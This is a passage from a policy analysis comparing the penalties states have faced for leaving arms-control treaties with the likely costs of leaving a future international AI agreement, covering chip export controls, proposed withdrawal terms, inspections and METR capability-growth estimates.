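Protection by allies explains better than size why North Korea suffered more for leaving a treaty than Estonia did, since North Korea has a far larger population and army. Canada and other NATO members that oppose landmines want Poland and the Baltic states to be able to hold the alliance's eastern border, so punishing those states would weaken their own defences. The United States, the alliance's strongest member, had no objection to mines in any case. It never joined the landmine ban, and Abramson reports that in December 2025 its defence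 secretary ordered a policy allowing American forces to use mines more widely.

But the five states could not be sure of that protection. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the ministers made their recommendation soon after the United States had suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies. A state with a protector has less to lose by leaving a treaty, and it has more use for the banned weapons if it doubts that the protector will defend it. In 2025 the states bordering Russia had allies who were unlikely to punish them for leaving, but they had some reason to fear that the United States, their most important ally, might not defend them.

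The subject of the treaty also matters, because few members had the direct reason to retaliate that Schmidt describes. A minefield in eastern Finland would endanger Russian soldiers and Finnish civilians but hardly anyone in Brazil or New Zealand. The five states had also not yet used their new freedom to do anything others might punish. Poland's deputy defence minister said his country would lay mines only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression", according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. The prime minister said Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours.

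Ukraine's case suggests that sympathy can protect a state even when its conduct is worse. Human Rights Watch describes growing signs that Ukrainian forces have used anti-personnel mines while still bound by the treaty. The other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to engage with them further. They took a firmer legal position than they had with the five departing states but apparently imposed no penalty.

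A better test would be an unprotected state leaving the landmine ban or an American ally leaving the NPT. Neither has happened, so these cases cannot fully separate the effect of having allies from the effect of leaving a treaty whose breakdown threatens few of its members.

### Iran outside the circle of protection

Iran could defend leaving the NPT with an argument much like Lithuania's, since Israel has never joined the treaty. As of early October 2026, Iran had not given notice and had not decided on the withdrawal bills described earlier. If it leaves, it would probably face a much harsher response than Lithuania did.

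Iran has no veto on the UN Security Council, and its possible protectors have been unreliable. Russia and China voted for the UN sanctions of December 2006, and neither prevented the strikes and naval blockade of 2026. Iran's oil gives some buyers, above all China, a reason to keep trading with it, but that has not spared it from sanctions.

Iran's legislators could reasonably conclude that belonging to the treaty has given Iran little protection. Since other governments have few sanctions left to impose, the main consequence of leaving would probably be more military action. The United States and Israel could treat a notice of withdrawal as evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and attack again during the three-month notice period.

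Iran would also lose a good argument by leaving. Campaign groups described the wars against Ukraine and Iran as illegal attacks by nuclear-armed states on states without nuclear weapons in a statement for the treaty's 2026 review conference, *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Governments would find it harder to defend Iran on these grounds if it gave up its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

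### The American exits of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced plans to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. The list is less drastic than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that only a handful of them are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some of the other bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up.

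The United States stayed in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. A powerful state can stay in the institutions it dominates and leave those it would miss least. Its exits seem to do it little harm partly because it avoids the ones that would do more.

In their brief of March 2026, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention no penalty imposed on the United States for these decisions, but many of the exits had not yet taken effect. The UN climate convention, for example, requires a year's notice, so the United States could not leave it before January 2027 (The Nation, 2026). The United States had already left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026, under an earlier decision (Arias).

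The best evidence that leaving can harm the United States is its decision to rejoin UNESCO in 2023, which it made partly because it wanted to help set global standards and did not want China to gain influence in its absence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that other countries could have agreed on the recent pandemic treaty, with its wide scope and binding rules, if the United States had still been part of the negotiations. The United States may therefore have lost a chance to shape the treaty, although this matters less if it would have refused to join anyway.

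Powerful states can even gain from threatening to leave. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, then negotiated lower costs for itself and stayed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that the departure of an economically powerful member seems to help an organisation survive, often because the organisation reforms or the member returns. But the members of the landmine ban would probably not rewrite it to win back a small state like Estonia.

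### Fewer agreements but less punishment

Schmidt finds that treaty members react more strongly when a major power leaves. This may still be consistent with the idea that powerful states suffer less for leaving, because his figures count later treaties, not sanctions. A major power could lose more cooperation in his data and still escape punishment.

Sanctioning a state that leaves a treaty is much harder for other governments than refusing to sign new treaties with it. To impose effective sanctions, a government has to give up trade and usually persuade others to do the same. A government that turns down a new treaty gives up only what the treaty would have brought, and it needs neither partners nor a public explanation. A great power can discourage sanctions by threatening to retaliate, but it cannot easily force dozens of governments to sign agreements they no longer trust it to keep.

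Other governments also lose more when a great power leaves a treaty than when a small state does. Suppose a treaty is worth $100 million a year to a country, of which $60 million depends on a great power taking part and $2 million on a small state. If having left an earlier treaty makes either of them 10 percentage points more likely to leave this one, the treaty's expected value to the country falls by $6 million a year if the great power left the earlier treaty, but by only $200,000 if the small state did. The country might therefore turn down a treaty with the great power but overlook the small state's earlier exit.

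France's experience after it left NATO's military structure in 1966 fits this account. France had a veto, nuclear weapons and a large economy, but according to Schmidt, the United States used France's isolation within the European Economic Community to push through a round of world trade talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and others also concluded the NPT without France, which did not join until 1992. France kept its security and its trade but had less influence over the rules others were making.

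Other states may also leave after a major power does. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Those states may simply have shared Britain's complaints, but each further departure leaves fewer members to object.

The delay makes these losses easy for leaders to ignore. In Schmidt's data, the reduction in cooperation is largest four years after an exit, when an American president who left a treaty in his first year would be finishing his term. Sanctions can begin within days, so a leader who expects them has a more immediate reason to stay.

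The table compares the main cases. The trade entries are rough judgements, and the last column excludes punishment for other conduct, such as nuclear tests and the invasion of Ukraine.

| Case | Security Council veto | Protector | Do others depend on its trade? | Penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties | Yes | Needs none | Heavily | No sanctions; some new weapons on the other side and lost overflights |
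| United States: 66 bodies, 2026 | Yes | Needs none | Heavily | No known penalty by March 2026; probably some lost influence |
| Russia: CFE Treaty | Yes | Needs none | Considerably in 2007, less by 2023 | No sanctions; lost NATO's data in 2011 and its ceilings in 2023 |
| France: NATO's military structure, 1966 | Yes | NATO allies | Considerably, in western Europe | Fewer shared treaties until about 1972 |
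| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland: landmine ban | No | NATO and the European Union | Somewhat, mainly within the European Union | Statements of regret; no known material penalty |
| Lithuania: cluster munitions ban | No | NATO and the European Union | Somewhat, mainly within the European Union | Condemnation by at least 47 countries; no known material penalty |
| North Korea: NPT | No | China, until the 2006 test | Very little | No UN sanctions for the exit alone |
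| Iran: NPT, still a member in October 2026 | No | Russia and China, unreliably | Some, for oil | None yet; further attacks are the main risk |

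## Whether leaving an AI agreement would cost more

No binding treaty limits the development of advanced AI, so no state has left one. Estimates of the cost of leaving must therefore rely on published proposals, the record of the arms treaties, and governments' existing use of AI chips as leverage. These suggest that the cost would depend mostly on which state left. A country that buys its chips abroad could lose much of its computing power, while the United States might lose very little.

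### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing to an AI agreement is a dialogue between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it in September 2026. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), promises an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statement refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

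In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would also compare how they test advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The governments also have not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

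Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. In early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

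Either country could leave these arrangements without notice and lose little except some goodwill and perhaps an early warning. The White House also has a voluntary accord with American AI companies, but that is not an agreement between states.

A binding AI treaty does not look close. Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

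### Two designs for leaving

The most detailed draft of a binding treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. Their agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Members would have to keep any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

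A member could leave by invoking "extraordinary events", as in the NPT, but would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and help the other members certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find.

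A state that left would still be exposed to what the draft calls protective actions. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, normally after trying sanctions. The other members would promise not to retaliate for such an attack.

Under the definition used for the five treaties, losing the chips counts as an exit cost, because a state that stayed and obeyed the rules could go on using them for permitted work. The risk of attack doesn't count, because the draft allows protective actions against members as well as outsiders. A state that secretly tried to build superintelligence while still in the agreement would risk the same attack. The attack would be a punishment for that attempt, much as UN sanctions punished North Korea for its nuclear tests.

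Finke proposes much easier terms, with four months' notice and no surrender of chips. Finke bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build facilities for them. A member that wants to stay ahead has to be free to act before the outsider finishes. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a very large one, using a gigawatt of power, would take twelve.

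This calculation could soon be out of date, since Finke points out that construction may get faster. The calculation also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

The two proposals differ so much because they guard against different dangers. Finke worries mainly that an outsider could overtake the members, so a member must be able to leave quickly. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about what a departing state would build, so that state must leave slowly and without its chips.

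Twelve months' notice is long for an arms treaty but has precedents. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two. Finke's four months would be towards the short end of the notice periods that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) compares.

Long notice periods should make sudden, opportunistic exits less attractive, according to the research reviewed in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020). They can also outlast the government that gave notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but under its rules the country could not leave until November 2020. The country rejoined under his successor 107 days later.

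But a departing state may not wait, just as the United States and Russia did not wait under the INF Treaty. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have even less reason to spend a year dismantling its data centres first. A requirement to surrender chips would work only if the other members could enforce it or had arranged beforehand to control the chips.

### Whether others could cut off the chips

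A country that imports AI chips depends on a few foreign companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC uses lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only one selling the most advanced kind. If the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments acted together, they could stop almost any country from buying more of these chips.

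The United States already uses this power without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The best chip China can buy, under licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200.

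In a cut-off, the owner of a foreign data centre could close a customer's account at once, but nobody could easily repossess chips that a country already holds. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rental by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On that forecast, other governments could not quickly take away the chips that provide about two-thirds of China's advanced compute, including the smuggled ones.

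Chips in a country's own data centres keep working until they break down or cost too much to run. It is less certain how long they remain useful for frontier AI, but we can estimate this roughly from American policy. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, and the United States still thought it worth controlling in late 2026. Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. An embargo would therefore probably take a few years to have its full effect on a country that had stocked up.

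China would be hard to isolate completely. Bessent says it is buying few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that American controls work. China also supplies minerals used in chips and military equipment, including gallium, germanium and antimony. In November it extended a pause on its restrictions on selling these to the United States, but it could bring the restrictions back.

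The present controls also reduce what China could lose by leaving an agreement. If the United States kept withholding its best chips after China joined, China would lose few chips by leaving. The threat of a cut-off would be much stronger if the agreement had first given China access to better chips.

The United States depends on Taiwan for chip manufacturing and on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, so in principle they could cut it off too. But both rely on American military support, and their companies earn a lot from American customers. As the strongest state, the United States would probably face the lightest penalties for leaving, as with the arms treaties.

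Members could reduce this inequality by building the penalty into the chips. Scher and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres.
- Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running.
- Members could keep their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left.

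With any of these measures, states could punish a withdrawal quickly and cheaply, which is rarely possible with sanctions. Unlike an embargo, the measures would also work on chips the country already held. Governments would be hard to persuade, because a rival with an off switch could use it in a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan. The draft's authors left these measures out and say it contains only minimal deterrents.

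### How soon rivals could resume

When a state leaves an arms treaty, its rivals usually need years to respond with new weapons. The first American Typhon launcher reached the Philippines almost five years after the INF Treaty ended. AI developers could respond much faster. Both proposals would let them keep data centres running for permitted work, and if the agreement collapsed, they could use many of the same chips to train larger models.

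Finding the staff might take longer. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research as well as training. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only a few hundred may be critical. After several years of restrictions, many of these people would have moved to other work. If the agreement had been short, a rival could probably restart within months, but after a ten-year agreement it might need longer.

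The leading country would have less to fear from this race than one trying to catch up. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries resumed development at once with that gap intact, the United States would keep its lead. By leaving, China would therefore lose a useful restraint on the United States, unless it had used the agreement to catch up. The gap could well narrow during the agreement, since Scher and colleagues accept that their version would give up the American lead.

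The departing state could also harm itself, which makes AI different from most weapons. A missile that Russia builds is dangerous mainly to other countries, but if the fears about superintelligence are right, a disaster in an American laboratory could kill Americans as easily as anyone else. Restarting the race would then be the most serious consequence of leaving. A government that believed this would be unlikely to leave, so one that did leave would probably think the danger exaggerated, though it would still face the same danger.

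### What monitoring would end

The draft agreement would give members far more information about one another than Open Skies or New START did. Members would declare where their chips were, track new ones from the factory and let inspectors check what the chips were used for. Officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each member would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year and admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China.

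A state that left would lose this view of its rivals just when they were free to start building again. Satellites could still show it new data centres and power lines, but not whether the chips inside were being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. The problem is similar to counting a missile's warheads from outside, but harder because software can change overnight. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project but could miss a small one.

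The remaining members would face the same uncertainty and might then prepare for the worst. Even during the notice period, they could have trouble checking on a powerful state. The draft requires consensus in its governing council before a challenge inspection, and the United States and China would be the council's first two members. If either gave notice, it could presumably block inspections of its own sites until it left. The other would have to rely on the continuous monitoring already in place.

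The United States and China would lose much less by ending their present dialogue, because it provides no inspections. Each would lose only a promised channel for warnings and some knowledge of how the other tests its models.

### Whether reputation would still matter

Finke assumes that great powers would have only minor material reasons to obey an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a state would lose fairly little by leaving, judging by the 7.9 per cent fall in shared ratifications that Schmidt found after other exits. The arms treaties give little reason to expect a larger loss, since the United States and Russia both found partners for new agreements after leaving old ones.

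Advanced AI could make reputation worth even less. States care about being trusted partly because they expect to need other countries later, for trade or defence. A country that used AI to produce most of what it now imports would need other countries less. Finke says it is uncertain whether reputation would keep its value, because that depends on whether states with advanced AI and states without it would still gain from trading with each other.

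A country with excellent AI would probably still need minerals, machines, electrical equipment and foreign customers for some time, and it could build chips faster with other countries' help. But it could also become such an attractive partner that others would overlook its exit from the agreement. It might then keep its trade and suffer little for breaking its commitment.

Reputation is also a weaker restraint because the loss of cooperation takes several years to peak. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage within two years would care little about treaties it might fail to sign after that.

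A quicker penalty could come through trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, led the first AI dialogue, and the two governments prepared the next one through their existing trade consultations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the same officials handled an AI treaty, one country's leaving might make the other less willing to extend a tariff deal. But China has so far tried to keep disputes over chips from ending the truce, which suggests that both governments may prefer to protect their trade.

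### What a state would gain by leaving

The United States left the ABM Treaty so that it could build missile defences, and the INF Treaty so that it could deploy one class of missile. Few people outside the armed forces and the defence industry stood to gain from either withdrawal. An AI agreement would hold back products that companies could sell to almost everyone, so shareholders, customers and finance ministries might all press a government to leave.

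Trump has already described the choice in terms of money and power. Frudd reports that he said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believed both claims would have a far stronger motive to leave an AI agreement than President Bush had to leave the ABM Treaty in 2001.

A state that left would gain less than the full value of AI, because Scher and colleagues' proposal would let people keep using existing AI and would allow research on specialised systems for medicine, materials and climate modelling. Leaving would add only the value of more capable general models, and only if the state had enough chips to train and run them.

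An example with invented numbers shows why chips matter so much. Two states each use 100 units of compute. Each unit earns $1 billion a year from work the agreement permits and would earn another $1 billion from work it forbids. One state makes its own chips and can replace them as they age. The other imports 60 units and rents 40 abroad. If the second state leaves the agreement, it immediately loses the 40 rented units, and 15 of its 60 imported units wear out each year, which it cannot replace.

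Assume also that leaving costs each state $50 billion a year in other ways, such as ordinary trade sanctions, new threats from rivals, lost information and lost reputation. Over four years the results are:

| Four-year total, in billions of invented dollars | Chip-making state | Chip-importing state |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from compute if it stays | 400 | 400 |
| Earnings from compute if it leaves | 800 | 300 |
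| Other losses from leaving | 200 | 200 |
| Net result of leaving | Gains 200 | Loses 300 |

The importer has 60 units in the first year, then 45, 30 and 15. That makes 150 unit-years at $2 billion each, or $300 billion, so it would be worse off even without the other losses. The chip-making state keeps all 100 units, earns twice as much from them and ends up better off.

In its first year after leaving, the importer would earn $120 billion from its 60 units, compared with $100 billion if it had stayed. If it believed that one year of unrestricted development would bring a lasting advantage, it might leave despite the later losses. It could also improve its position by buying extra chips before giving notice, so a surge in purchases would be a useful warning to the other members.

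The terms Scher and colleagues propose would change the result. If each state had to give up all its chips before leaving, both would lose the $400 billion they could have earned by staying, before counting any other loss. Making chips would no longer protect a state, because it would have to give up its chipmaking equipment too. But this holds only if the other members could make the chip-making state comply.

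The example assumes the other losses are equal for both states. A large chip-making country would probably face fewer sanctions than a small importer, so the real gap could be wider.

### How far AI could advance during the notice period

The right notice period depends partly on how quickly AI improves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent.

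The number of doublings is the notice period divided by the doubling time. Two multiplied by itself that many times gives the growth in task length:

growth = 2^(notice period ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | 4 months' notice | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.4 doublings (2.6 times) | 2.1 doublings (4.1 times) | 4.1 doublings (17 times) |
| 4.2 months | 1.0 doubling (1.9 times) | 1.4 doublings (2.7 times) | 2.9 doublings (7.2 times) |
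| 196 days | 0.6 doublings (1.5 times) | 0.9 doublings (1.9 times) | 1.9 doublings (3.6 times) |

If a developer outside the agreement had models that could handle one-day tasks, then at the middle rate its models would handle tasks of about two days by the end of Finke's notice period, and tasks of about a week by the end of the 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A member worried about that developer would find a 12-month wait very hard to accept.

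The table is a poor guide to progress inside the agreement. Members would still be bound by its limits during the notice period, so their models should improve slowly or not at all. The figures show roughly how much progress members could make in the same amount of time after the limits ended, if they could quickly return to the old pace.

The published trends come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their spending on chips and research. A state that had lost its chip supply could not keep up that pace. The tests also measure success on selected tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful or dangerous. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 reduced the values for some recent models by up to 20 per cent. Negotiators of a real treaty should therefore use a range of doubling times and update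 it often.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, a year allows more than three times the growth. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which was short compared with the years needed to develop a missile, so a state that obeyed the requirement gave up very little. In AI, the same six months could matter a great deal, both to the state waiting to leave and to the states preparing for its exit.

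### Which states would pay more

The best argument that leaving an AI agreement would bring heavier penalties than leaving the arms treaties did is that the other members would have more to fear. States could wait forty-five months before sanctioning North Korea because a small nuclear programme was not an immediate danger to most of them. Members of an AI agreement could not safely wait that long if they thought a departing state might build superintelligence in two years. Because a disaster could reach every country, each member would also have its own reason to act and would be less tempted to leave the punishment to others.

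The other members would also have better means of punishing a state that left. They could close its accounts at foreign data centres in a day and stop its chip deliveries soon afterwards. These measures would directly weaken the AI programme that worried them, whereas the ban on North Korea's seafood and textile exports could only put indirect pressure on its weapons programme. If the state's chips already had off switches, the other members could stop the programme before it produced anything.

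The strongest argument that leaving would cost less is that these measures work worst against the states most likely to matter. The United States leads in AI and designs most of the chips, and China is trying to build a complete supply chain of its own. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, and both have nuclear weapons, which makes a threat to bomb their data centres hard to believe. They would also write the agreement, and neither has much reason to accept terms that would let the other shut down its economy. The agreement they signed might be closer to Finke's proposal, or to the present dialogue, than to the draft by Scher and colleagues.

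The gains from leaving could also arrive before most of the losses. A state with a large stock of chips could train new models for a year or two before an embargo did much damage, and its loss of reputation would take even longer to hurt it. If AI then made the country much richer or stronger, its former partners might decide that they had to work with it again.

Four facts would do most to settle the disagreement:

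- whether the departing state can make its own advanced chips, or has enough of them to last until the new AI pays off
- whether the other members can disable its chips from outside
- whether the agreement has given it chips, trade or security that it would lose by leaving
- whether the other members fear its AI enough to accept losses of their own in order to stop it

A country that imports its chips and has no strong protector would probably lose more by leaving an AI agreement than any state lost just by leaving one of the five arms treaties. The United States would probably lose little at first, and could even profit greatly, unless the fears about superintelligence proved correct. China falls between the two, and it will have less to lose by leaving as its own chips improve. Members who want China to lose a lot by leaving therefore have a reason to agree soon on controls built into chips,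 while China still wants foreign ones.
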